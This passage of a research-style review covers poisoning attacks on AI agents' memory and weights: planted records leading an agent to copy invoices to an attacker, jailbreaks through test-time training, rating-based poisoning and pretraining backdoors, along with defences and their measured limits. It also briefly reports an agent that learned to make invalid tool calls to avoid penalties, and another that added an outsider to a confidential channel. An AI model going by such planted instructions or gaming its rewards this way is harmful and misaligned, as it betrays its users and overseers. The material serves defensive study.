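Dash and colleagues recommend separating outside content from the user's words earlier, so that the agent does not treat the two as equivalent when it decides what to save. They also recommend that compaction distinguish between the two. They did not test either measure.

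Expiry dates address a different weakness. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier's document with payment instructions valid until 30 June. The agent saves the account details without the date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into the wrong account. A stored expiry date would have prevented this payment. Expiry does little against a record the agent uses soon after saving it, and a general time limit would also remove genuine preferences. Forgetting also made the agent less accurate in Wang and colleagues' tests.

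### Trust scores at retrieval

A system with source labels can use them to rank search results. The product in Karunanidhi's tests adds a trust term to the usual similarity score:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms

The weights w_s and w_t set the importance of similarity and trust. Trust is 0 for untrusted records and 0.7 for records of the user's own conversations. If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted record outranks one of the user's when its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s.

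With the product's default weights, w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, that threshold is 0.175. The false records had an advantage of 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions. As the formula predicts, the defence had almost no effect. Accuracy was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. But a threshold this large excludes nearly all untrusted records, true or false. In a test without any attack, Karunanidhi labelled the records that contained the correct answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the search returned none of those records for any of the 120 questions. The agent mostly said it did not know, which is safer than a wrong answer but makes the memory useless for anything learned from email or the web. An attacker could exploit this by routing genuine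 information through an untrusted channel.

As an alternative, Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved records may be untrusted, but has not built such a system. The limit would have to be low, because only three in fifteen of the records retrieved in the undefended test were false.

In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues proposed a defence that gives each memory record a trust score based on the record itself. It checks whether the agent's code is safe, relevant and correct, looks for wording typical of known attacks, and lowers the score as the record ages. The memory search excludes records whose score is too low.

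The results depended almost entirely on which model did the scoring. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records, which kept out any malicious records but left memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each of them a perfect score of 1.0. Of these 82, 54 were malicious, and a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would not have removed any of them. The defence also compared the agent's answers with the correct answers in the test data, which a deployed system would not have.

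Both models are old, and *MemPoison* reports a better result for a version of this defence, which cut the overall rate of changed behaviour from 62.55% to 27.27%, while accuracy without an attack fell by about 1.4 percentage points.

### Comparing and checking retrieved records

A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence by Wei, Yang and colleagues, compares related memories and treats those that depart from the consensus as suspect. This suits agents that store worked examples, because examples of similar tasks should lead to similar reasoning. Torres and colleagues point out that it does not apply to a store of separate facts, such as a colleague's email address, because there is no reasoning to compare. The defence could also fail when planted records outnumber legitimate ones, as they can after a MINJA attack.

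AM-Sentry includes a retrieval screen, in which a model reviews each memory alongside the user's request and drops those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Together, this screen and the strictest save policy reduced the attack's average success rate to below 12% with three models and to 20% with Llama. Without a defence, planted memories changed the agents' behaviour in about 60% of tests.

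Torres and colleagues measured how much the defence worsened an agent's answers in a simulated week of office email and meetings, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the correct ones. The stricter settings typically lowered the score of an agent using A-Mem by 0.01 to 0.04. The score fell further with Llama because it blocked legitimate memories indiscriminately. The attackers in these tests were unaware of the defence, so an attacker who designs emails to pass the checklist may succeed more often than the reported rates.

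A defence can wrongly discard many memories with little loss of accuracy. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested simple versions of several defences on ordinary conversations that contained no attack. One filter used a model to judge each retrieved memory separately. It dropped 2.2% of the memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two should have been dropped. Twenty-six were relevant to the question, but removing them made a correct answer wrong in only three cases. Overall accuracy did not detectably change, and the filter used 3% more tokens.

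A similar filter at the write stage blocked only 0.4% of messages. Bhowmik suggests that the retrieval filter did worse because it received a short extracted fact without the question or the original message. It also checked the same memory each time a search returned it, so one mistake could affect several answers.

Some records can be checked against evidence instead of by their wording. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) addresses forged notes claiming that a safety step has already been done. An earlier filter, SENTINEL, looked for suspicious phrases and for claims such as many previous runs. A language model that had SENTINEL's list of signals could reword the notes and reduce its protection to zero. The newer defence looks up the claimed step in a log of actions that the agent's software executed. Each log entry carries a cryptographic code linked to the entry before it, which exposes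 later tampering. Rewording a note can't create a log entry, but the log can't expose false claims about the outside world.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Even if the model treats a planted record as true, software can still block the resulting action. OpenAI blocked one kind of action when it closed the image channel that carried data out of ChatGPT.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, applies the idea to agents in general. As Karunanidhi describes it, CaMeL separates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (the information those steps handle) and attaches permissions to each piece of data. If a user asks the agent to send an invoice to a customer, that request determines the steps, so a stranger's email that the agent reads along the way cannot add another recipient. If an address comes from that email, its permissions can prevent the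 agent from sending the invoice there.

Long-term memory complicates this because the permissions have to be stored with each record. If the stranger's rule reappears in a later session as the user's own preference, the software will treat it as part of the request. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore combines memory that preserves source information with a check before risky actions. The check uses the platform's own data about the source, so softer wording in a summary cannot give a record more authority.

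Such rules can also block legitimate requests. For example, a customer may really have asked for invoices to go to a new address, but the agent would still have to ask the user. The rules also do not stop an agent from giving bad advice, because a false record about a product or a medicine can change an answer without the agent calling any tool.

### Deleting a planted record

A user can read a text memory, look for its source and delete it, after which it no longer enters the model's context. Deletion does not reverse actions the agent has already taken. It may also miss other records that have come to contain the same content, as happened often in *MemoryDojo*.

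The following example is invented. An agent reads a stranger's email in session 4 and builds up three records over the next eight sessions.

| Record | Session | Text | Derived from |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 4 | The user wants all invoices copied to an outside address | The stranger's email |
| B | 9 | Sent the October invoice to the customer and copied it to the outside address | Record A and the user's request |
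| C | 12 | Invoice procedure: attach a PDF, send it to the customer, copy the outside address | Record B and a genuine note about PDFs |

In session 15 the user finds record A, recognises it as false and deletes it. In session 16 the user asks for another invoice. The search returns record C, and the agent copies the invoice to the attacker again. Record C does not mention the email and looks like established practice.

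If the system had saved the last column of the table, a program could follow the links from A to B and from B to C, then remove the final step from C while keeping the genuine note about PDFs. Record B accurately describes what the agent did, so an investigator might want to keep it, but outside the memory that the agent searches. Without the links, the user could search for the outside address. That works here but would miss a summary that called the address "the usual archive". Restoring a backup from before session 4 would remove all three records, along with everything genuine the agent had learned since.

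Agents are not reliable at cleaning up their own memory either. *MemSecBench*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues, planted false content in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then asked each agent to repair its memory without saying which record was false. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required genuine memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The repairs started from the memory just after the planting, before the agent had acted on the planted content, so the test did not include later records like B and C.

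The form of storage affects what a clean-up has to find. In one case, the same rule about sharing smart-home data was stored as a line in a text file, a database row with an embedding, a row linked to separate entries for names and topics, or a note with generated keywords and tags. But the outcome did not depend only on storage. With GPT-5.5 and A-Mem, the agent repaired its memory without losing genuine records in 93.3% of cases on OpenClaw and 24.0% on Hermes.

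## What changes when the input updates the weights

When a system remembers by updating its weights, an attacker's text can affect later answers even if no search retrieves it. The effect depends on how long the system keeps the updates, and on whether a model that has learned to predict an instruction will also follow it. Researchers have shown that such updates can weaken a model's refusals, but in their experiments the attacker is the user, not a stranger whose email the agent reads.

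### A test-time update

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, train a model on text while the model is reading it. For each token, the model makes a prediction from the text so far, and the system calculates a loss:

ℓ_t(W) = −log p_W(x_t)

Here x_t is the token that actually came next, W stands for the weights, and p_W(x_t) is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 3.0 if it was 5%, so surprising text produces a larger loss. The system then changes the weights:

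W_new = W_old − η∇ℓ_t(W_old)

This is the gradient step described earlier. The gradient, ∇ℓ_t, gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. In practice, the system averages the gradient over about 1,000 tokens before each step, then processes the next tokens with the new weights.

Neither formula depends on who wrote the text. If an agent built this way opened an inbox, the emails would become training data along with the user's request. The model's own output would also become training data once there was enough of it to fill a batch.

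Only some of the weights change. Tandon and colleagues update certain layers in the last quarter of the network and add fixed layers beside them to protect what the model learned earlier. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates one matrix in selected layers of an existing model. Other systems update only an adapter.

The main reason to let the input update the weights is to handle long text. An ordinary model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so it gets slower as the text grows. Tandon and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model takes the same time per token at any length, and was 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary model at 128,000 tokens. Feng, Luo and colleagues' method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a long-text benchmark from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens.

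### A worked example

Suppose a very small model has to complete the sentence "Copy the invoice to..." with either "archive" or "nobody". It represents the question as a list of numbers, x, called features, and calculates the probability of "archive" from a list of weights, w:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

The product w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. All the weights start at zero, so the two options start with even odds. The feature vector x has length 1, so the squares of the features add up to 1.

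The model now trains on one text in which the answer is "archive". For this model, a gradient step adds η(1 − p)x to the weights, where η is the step size and p is the current probability of "archive". With η = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the step adds 0.2x. This raises the score w·x from 0 to 0.2 and the probability of "archive" from 50% to 55%.

A question about receipts has features x′ that partly overlap with those of the invoice question, with x·x′ = 0.5. Its score rises by half as much, to 0.1, and the probability of "archive" becomes 52.5%, although the model has never trained on text about receipts. The last column of the table shows the result of ten more steps on the same text.

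| Question | Feature overlap | After 1 step | After 11 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invoices (trained) | 1.0 | 55.0% | 80.6% |
| Receipts | 0.5 | 52.5% | 67.1% |
| Unrelated | 0.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Later steps change the weights less because the model by then predicts the text better. For the same reason, text the model already predicts well changes the weights little, while an unusual rule from a stranger would change them more.

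The overlap is the cosine similarity that memory systems use to find records. A search returns only a few records, but the update shifts the answer to every question that shares features with the trained one.

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, give a general version of this calculation for a language model with an adapter. Let y be a possible answer to a later request. After a series of updates, the change in its log-probability is approximately:

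log p_new(y) − log p_old(y) ≈ Σ_t ⟨Δφ_t, g_y⟩

Δφ_t is the change that update t made to the adapter. The gradient g_y gives the direction of movement that would make the answer y more likely. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching numbers in two lists and adds the results. If an update moves the adapter partly in the direction of g_y, the inner product is positive and y becomes more likely.

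For the receipt question, Δφ is 0.2x and g_y is 0.5x′, so the formula gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The exact change is 0.049. The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the updates grow.

Feng, Luo and colleagues prove a related result for their method. Under simplifying assumptions, one update raises the score of the trained next token in proportion to the step size and the similarity of the features, and leaves other tokens' scores almost unchanged.

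### How long an update lasts

Many systems discard their weight updates quickly. Tandon and colleagues' model begins every text with the same initial weights, and Feng, Luo and colleagues reset theirs at the end of each document so that nothing carries over to the next. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes attacks on systems whose adapted weights last for a single answer. With resets like these, an attacker's text can influence the current task but not a later session, much like an ordinary prompt injection in an agent without memory.

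Feng, Qu and colleagues study a chat service that answers each message, trains an adapter on that message, and uses the adapter for the next answer. The service keeps these updates for the whole conversation and deletes the adapter when the session ends.

Personalisation requires updates that last longer. *WASP* (2026) describes a system that carries a compact numerical summary of a user's preferences from one batch of interactions to the next and generates a new adapter from it. The system updates the adapter only when the user's conversations no longer fit it. *ProTTT* (2026) uses test-time training to build a lasting memory of a user and add to it over time. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) averages the updates made for many separate queries into one adapter, which then serves all later queries. If those queries came from different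 people, one person's input could affect another's answers.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a trade-off between resetting a model's weights and keeping the updates. Resetting keeps users and tasks separate but discards useful experience. If the updates are kept, the weights can drift or collapse over time, and information about one user may leak into other contexts. Only kept updates are comparable to a record planted through memory injection.

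### Predicting an instruction and obeying it

Suppose a system trains on an email that contains the sentence "Copy every invoice to the outside address". The model becomes more likely to write that sentence, especially in similar emails. To obey it, an agent would have to add a recipient when calling its email tool, in a conversation where nobody has mentioned the rule. The loss doesn't reward that tool call, so training makes it more likely only if that happens to be a side effect of learning to predict the sentence.

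Models sometimes act on statements they have seen only in training. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) call this out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes how they trained a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including a German-speaking one called Pangolin. When later prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German. In follow-up work by Treutlein and colleagues, models inferred a concept from many training texts, none of which was enough to identify it alone, and used it in new tasks.

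Larger models may be better at this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) first trained models on descriptions of how certain chatbots behave, then on examples of one chatbot's behaviour. The descriptions helped GPT-4o learn the behaviour more readily, but made no significant difference for the smaller GPT-4o mini. In that experiment, the descriptions affected how the model responded to later training more than they changed its behaviour directly.

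Training text about AI systems in general can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised them. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

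A model can also generalise from examples of behaviour that never state a rule. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a case in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act as though it lived in the nineteenth century. Inspecting the training text for a forbidden instruction would not have revealed this.

But the amount of training matters. To make a model believe a false statement, researchers commonly generate thousands of documents that treat it as true. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and 1 to 10 documents per idea, or 3,000 to 30,000 documents per fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained on 10,000 documents per fact held to the false facts under repeated challenge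 better than models given them in the prompt.

A system that updates its weights at test time might take only one update step on a stranger's email. Studies of out-of-context reasoning show that a model can act on a statement it was trained on, but not that training on it once is enough. An attack would be more likely to work if the system read the same claim many times or took unusually large steps.

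### Updates during a conversation

Feng, Qu and colleagues tested whether a user could weaken a model's safety training through a service's own updates. They measured whether jailbreaks succeeded, meaning attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. They prepared 100 fixed conversations, one for each of 100 harmful requests. In each conversation, the service trained its adapter on the user's first eleven messages, one after another, and the twelfth message was the harmful request. The adapter never trained on that request or on the model's answers.

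The researchers sent the same user messages to each model twice, once with updates switched on and once with the weights frozen. The table shows how often a scoring model judged that the final answer complied. "One answer" means the model always chose the most likely next token. "Ten answers" counts a request as a success if at least one of ten randomly sampled answers complied.

| Model | One answer, frozen | One answer, updated | Ten answers, frozen | Ten answers, updated |
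|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Updating the weights raised the attack's success rate by an average of 13.00 percentage points with one answer and 22.25 points with ten. The ten-answer rate more than doubled for each of the two models that had best resisted the attack when their weights were frozen.

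The conversation alone was often enough for the attack to succeed against the Qwen models, so most of its success did not depend on weight updates. The increase from updates is still informative, because the service trained the model to predict the user's messages, and this made the model more willing to answer a related request even though the messages did not demonstrate that behaviour.

To check that the content of the updates mattered, Feng, Qu and colleagues continued the conversation as before but trained the adapter on other texts. The next table gives the ten-answer success rates and their average across the four models.

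| Text used for updates | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (frozen) | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% | 43.8% |
| The attacker's messages | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% | 66.0% |
| Harmless text, same topic | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% | 43.5% |
| Harmful text, other topic | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% | 48.3% |
| Harmless text, other topic | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% | 43.5% |

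The increase largely disappeared unless the text was both harmful and on the same topic as the final request. The inner-product formula would lead us to expect this, because updates from such text have the most in common with an answer to that request. Some results fit this pattern less well, such as the rise from 20% to 30% for Llama with harmless text on the same topic. With only 100 requests, part of that variation may be chance.

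Updates can influence the final answer by changing the adapter and by changing the model's earlier answers, which remain in the conversation. Feng, Qu and colleagues separated these effects in Qwen3-8B by pairing the conversation from one session with the adapter from another. Each cell gives the one-answer rate followed by the ten-answer rate.

| Conversation in the context | Original weights | Updated adapter |
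|---|---:|---:|
| From the frozen session | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the updated session | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

With the frozen session's conversation, the adapter raised the one-answer rate by 7 points and the ten-answer rate by 4. Changing only the conversation raised these rates by 1 and 13 points, respectively. Much of the gain over ten answers therefore came from text that the updated model had written earlier in the session.

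The bottom row is the closest the study comes to testing a new session with an old adapter. There, the updates raised the ten-answer rate from 5% to 35%. But the adapter alone succeeded far less often than the conversation alone, so text in the context was still the stronger influence.

The adapter's effect was also largely specific to its own topic. With no conversation in the context, it raised the one-answer rate for its session's own request from 1% to 8%, but the rate for the other 99 requests reached only 2.1%. Updates gave no consistent advantage to two other kinds of multi-turn attack, whose earlier messages avoided explicitly harmful requests. All the models were small, and larger ones might respond differently. A filter on incoming messages caught every conversation in the main test before the final request. The results therefore show a weakness in one kind of update under favourable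 conditions.

### Training on examples of compliance

Antonelli and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, but gave the attacker more control over what the model learns. They tested three kinds of training data:

- the harmful request alone
- five other harmful requests, each followed by the opening words of a compliant answer
- the harmful request followed by the opening words of a compliant answer

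The system reset the weights after each answer. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that the model complied with in at least one of ten answers after five steps of adapter training.

| Model | No updates | Request alone | Five other examples | Request and answer opening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 8% | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 4% | 100% | 96% |
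| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 22% | 98% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 94% | 92% |

Training on the request alone had little effect on most models. Antonelli and colleagues report that it raised the average success rate from 4% to 17%, but the 17% uses the number of training steps that worked best for each model. With the same number of steps for all seven models, the average was between about 6% and 13%. The two largest models hardly changed under any setting. Llama 3 70B never exceeded 8%, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded 2%. The researchers did not tune the training separately for these two models, so a stronger effect is possible.

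Training on compliant openings was much more effective, although the examples contained no complete harmful answers. The model learned to begin by agreeing, and then often continued to comply. This fits the distinction between predicting and obeying, because the examples demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants, while a request alone does not.

The average success rate was 10.9% when the same five examples were in the context and the weights weren't updated, and 94.9% after five steps of training on them. Here the weights had a far stronger influence than the context, the reverse of the result for Qwen3-8B in Feng, Qu and colleagues' study. The training data probably explains much of the difference, because one system learned from users' messages and the other from examples of compliance. The number and size of the training steps also differed.

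The effect also spread between categories of harm. Antonelli and colleagues trained four models on examples from one category, such as harassment or cybercrime, and tested them on the others. The average success rate was above 85% in almost every combination. The training may have carried over so easily because an agreeable opening suits nearly any request.

The same approach worked through a commercial service for training models. After ten steps, GPT-OSS 120B complied at least once with every request when trained on the five examples, and with 98% of them when trained on the request and the answer opening. Training on the request alone left the compliance rate at zero. Few ordinary chat services would let a user supply training answers, so these high rates do not apply to a system that trains only on what its users type.

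In another kind of test-time learning, the model trains on its own answers. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that generates many answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. The researchers mixed harmful requests into a set of maths problems. If a model mostly refused the requests, training usually made it refuse more often. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 36% to 2%. On another set, where the same model already complied 82% of the time, compliance rose to 94%.

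In these tests, the injected requests also reduced how much the training improved maths performance. After training that included ordinary, harmless requests, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 20% of harmful requests, up from 4%. The model's own answers determine what it learns, so an attacker's text can have the opposite of its intended effect, and innocent text can weaken the model's refusals.

### Text from a third party

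In the experiments by Feng, Qu and colleagues and by Antonelli and colleagues, the attacker supplies the training text and also asks the later question. Khattar and colleagues mix the attacker's requests into the test data, but they too measure how the model responds to harmful requests. A stranger who sends an email cannot choose what the user asks next and usually cannot attach an answer for the model to train on. To have the same effect as a planted text record, the email would have to change what the agent does for its user in a later session.

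A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment in which a third party's document planted lasting behaviour through weight updates. The search was not exhaustive, so such an experiment may exist.

The closest result comes from *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a version of OpenClaw that learns from its user's feedback. In the learning phase, the user repeatedly asks the agent to read a document and carry out the task described in it, then thanks it when it succeeds. The system converts the feedback into rewards and uses them to update an adapter. Later, a third party puts a similar task in a new document, but the user asks only for a report or a summary.

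After the updates, the agent's success rate on the stranger's task, averaged over five tasks, rose by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In one case, an agent that should only have sent a summary of a Slack post also added an outsider to a confidential channel. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to carry out tasks it found in documents without learning that the user had to authorise them.

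This experiment shows that ordinary use can make an agent more vulnerable to a later prompt injection. It does not test weight-level injection, because the stranger has no influence on the learning phase. A version that saved its lessons as text had the same problem, with increases of 14.0 to 48.8 points. But the researchers could read the faulty lesson, which told the agent to execute instructions embedded in a file. They could also correct it by adding conversations in which the user approved when the agent left such instructions alone. This cut one model's rate from 35.8% to 5.8%.

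The components a stranger would need to inject content into a model's weights already exist, but in separate work. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) describes several ways to turn a document into an adapter, so an update can come from text the user didn't write. *WASP* and *ProTTT* keep what they learn about a user. A system with both abilities could carry the effect of a stranger's document into later sessions. Whether it did would depend partly on which text it trained on. Feng, Qu and colleagues' service trains only on the user's messages, so it would not train on an email that the agent fetched with a tool, but it would train on one that the user pasted into the chat.

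An attack might also work in two steps. Suppose an agent reads the email about invoices, follows it once as an ordinary prompt injection, and then trains on its own output. The training text would include an example of the agent adding the outside address. Judging by Antonelli and colleagues' results, this example could affect the agent much more than the email's instruction alone. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require an agent that keeps its updates after the email has left the context.

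## How user and agent records reach shared weights

Companies also collect conversations, ratings and records of agents' work, and use some of this material to train a later version of a model that many people share. An attacker's content takes longer to have an effect this way, but it could reach people who never received the attacker's email and whose own saved memories contain nothing suspicious.

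### Data that companies collect

In 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, Anthropic had not previously trained on this data, unlike its competitors. The choice applies only to new or resumed sessions, and users can change it later. If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data, including feedback such as thumbs ratings, for five years. OpenAI has a similar setting for personal accounts.

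A coding session can include files and web pages the agent read, so it may contain text written by strangers. The effect of that text on the model depends on whether the company selects the session for training and which parts of it the model learns to produce.

Most companies train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Their own company, Cursor, makes a code editor and works much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor releases a version, records which suggestions people accept, and has the data for the next training step within two hours. A simplified version of its reward gives 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

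0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes a similar process for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The training signals include whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. Cursor adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and can release it after about five hours.

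At least one widely used product has therefore updated shared weights from live use. It is unclear whether Composer still learned this way in late 2026, when Cursor's homepage, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under models. Other companies may do something similar. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software that connects a deployed coding agent to the same kind of training.

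Composer has picked up unwanted behaviour from this process without any attacker. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples never earned a negative reward, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor noticed and began counting invalid calls as failures. Neither of Cursor's posts discusses users who deliberately try to steer the model.

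### Agent sessions as training examples

Developers also train agents on records of completed tasks. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulate a common version of this in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. The simulated developer keeps only sessions in which an agent solved a programming problem, and trains the model to reproduce the agent's own words and commands. The text that the agent read stays in the context, but the model is not trained to predict it.

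This protects against some planted text but not against the actions that text causes. If a planted record led the agent to copy an invoice to an outside address, the model would still train on that step, as in the two-step attack suggested at the end of the previous section. The session would probably pass as a success because the customer received the invoice.

A correct result also does not prove that a record is safe to train on. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning in a training set but left the questions and correct answers unchanged. For instance, changes to the reasoning in chemistry problems could make a model recommend a certain product when someone later asked about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on tasks absent from the training data. The models also scored 10–15% higher on standard reasoning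 tests, which would encourage developers to use the data. Because the attacker in this study publishes a dataset for others to download, the study does not show that someone could get the same reasoning into a company's logs through an email.

A third route would turn an agent's saved notes into weights. The research systems WASP and ProTTT build a lasting memory of a user through adapters or test-time training, but the memories that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show their users are text.

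### Who an update affects

If training on the stranger's rule about invoices makes the model tend to add the outside address, the effect depends on where the system stores the update.

| Update kept in | Who it can affect | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A session adapter | The user, in the current conversation | When the system deletes the adapter after the session |
| A per-user adapter | The same user, in later sessions | When the system resets the adapter or later training overrides the rule |
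| The shared model | Anyone who uses the model | When the company retrains or replaces the model |

An update to the shared model resembles a record in the shared memory that MINJA attacks, except that it doesn't have to be retrieved to have an effect. A model can also be shared more narrowly. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, in which one employee's sessions could affect colleagues.

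As the scope grows, the planted rule is mixed with more data. It might be one of 200 texts (0.5%) used to train a single user's adapter, but one of 100 million (0.000001%) used to train a shared model. If the rule's influence depended on its share of the data, any one user would pose little risk to a large company.

### Ratings from a single user

Some companies use preference training, which makes answers that users rate highly more likely and those they rate poorly less likely. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way to abuse this training. Users can rate answers but cannot write them, so the researchers got the model to write the answer they wanted.

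The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it chooses the false one. In a stronger version, the prompt also includes a question that other people might later ask. One test used an invented animal called a "wag".

The random choice matters because of how training works. In the two-answer example from the previous section, a step on an answer with probability p moves the weights in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker can reward the false answer only when the model gives it, which happens with probability p. The average gain per attempt is therefore proportional to:

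p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.0475 when p is 5%, because the attacker rarely gets anything to upvote, and also when p is 95%, because the model has little left to learn. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, close to the ideal 50%. The researchers could not train GPT-5, so they ran the rest of the attack on two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each and mainly report results for one of them, Zephyr.

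The experiment used simulated ratings instead of attacking a live service. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. Training used KTO, a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Afterwards, the model was asked about the topic without the instruction to choose at random.

When the model had to pick one of two statements, it chose the false one about the wag 65% of the time, up from 5%. Without the added question during training, the figure was 51%. For a false report about the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model also chose code with a known security flaw 53% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

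On open questions, which are closer to normal use, the model wrote the flawed code in 60% of its solutions. But it went back to its usual answers about the wag and the stock market in tests with up to 5,000 ratings, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new fact.

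The attack's effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was 11% in the two-choice test and 5% on open questions. Both figures are far below 51% or 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call the result comparable to KTO.

When the researchers put the false answers about the wag directly into the training data, the model gave those answers in response to 93% of open questions. Preference training can therefore change what a model presents as fact, and the attacker's main difficulty is supplying good examples through ratings alone. A single user could plausibly submit the 200 ratings used in the smaller tests, but it is much less plausible that one user would submit 5,000 and account for half of a company's data. Commercial services may also have safeguards that these experiments did not include.

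The most relevant result for shared models is that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false stock market report 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the malicious ratings all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary ones mostly push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect.

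### The number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. They planted a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. This one was meant to make the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and a string of random tokens.

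Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's data. Each model received about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so larger models received more of it. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

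The pattern also held for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The fine-tuning backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. If so, in a system that learns from each session, a rule that appears in a few hundred sessions over several weeks could have more influence than the same number of copies in one file.

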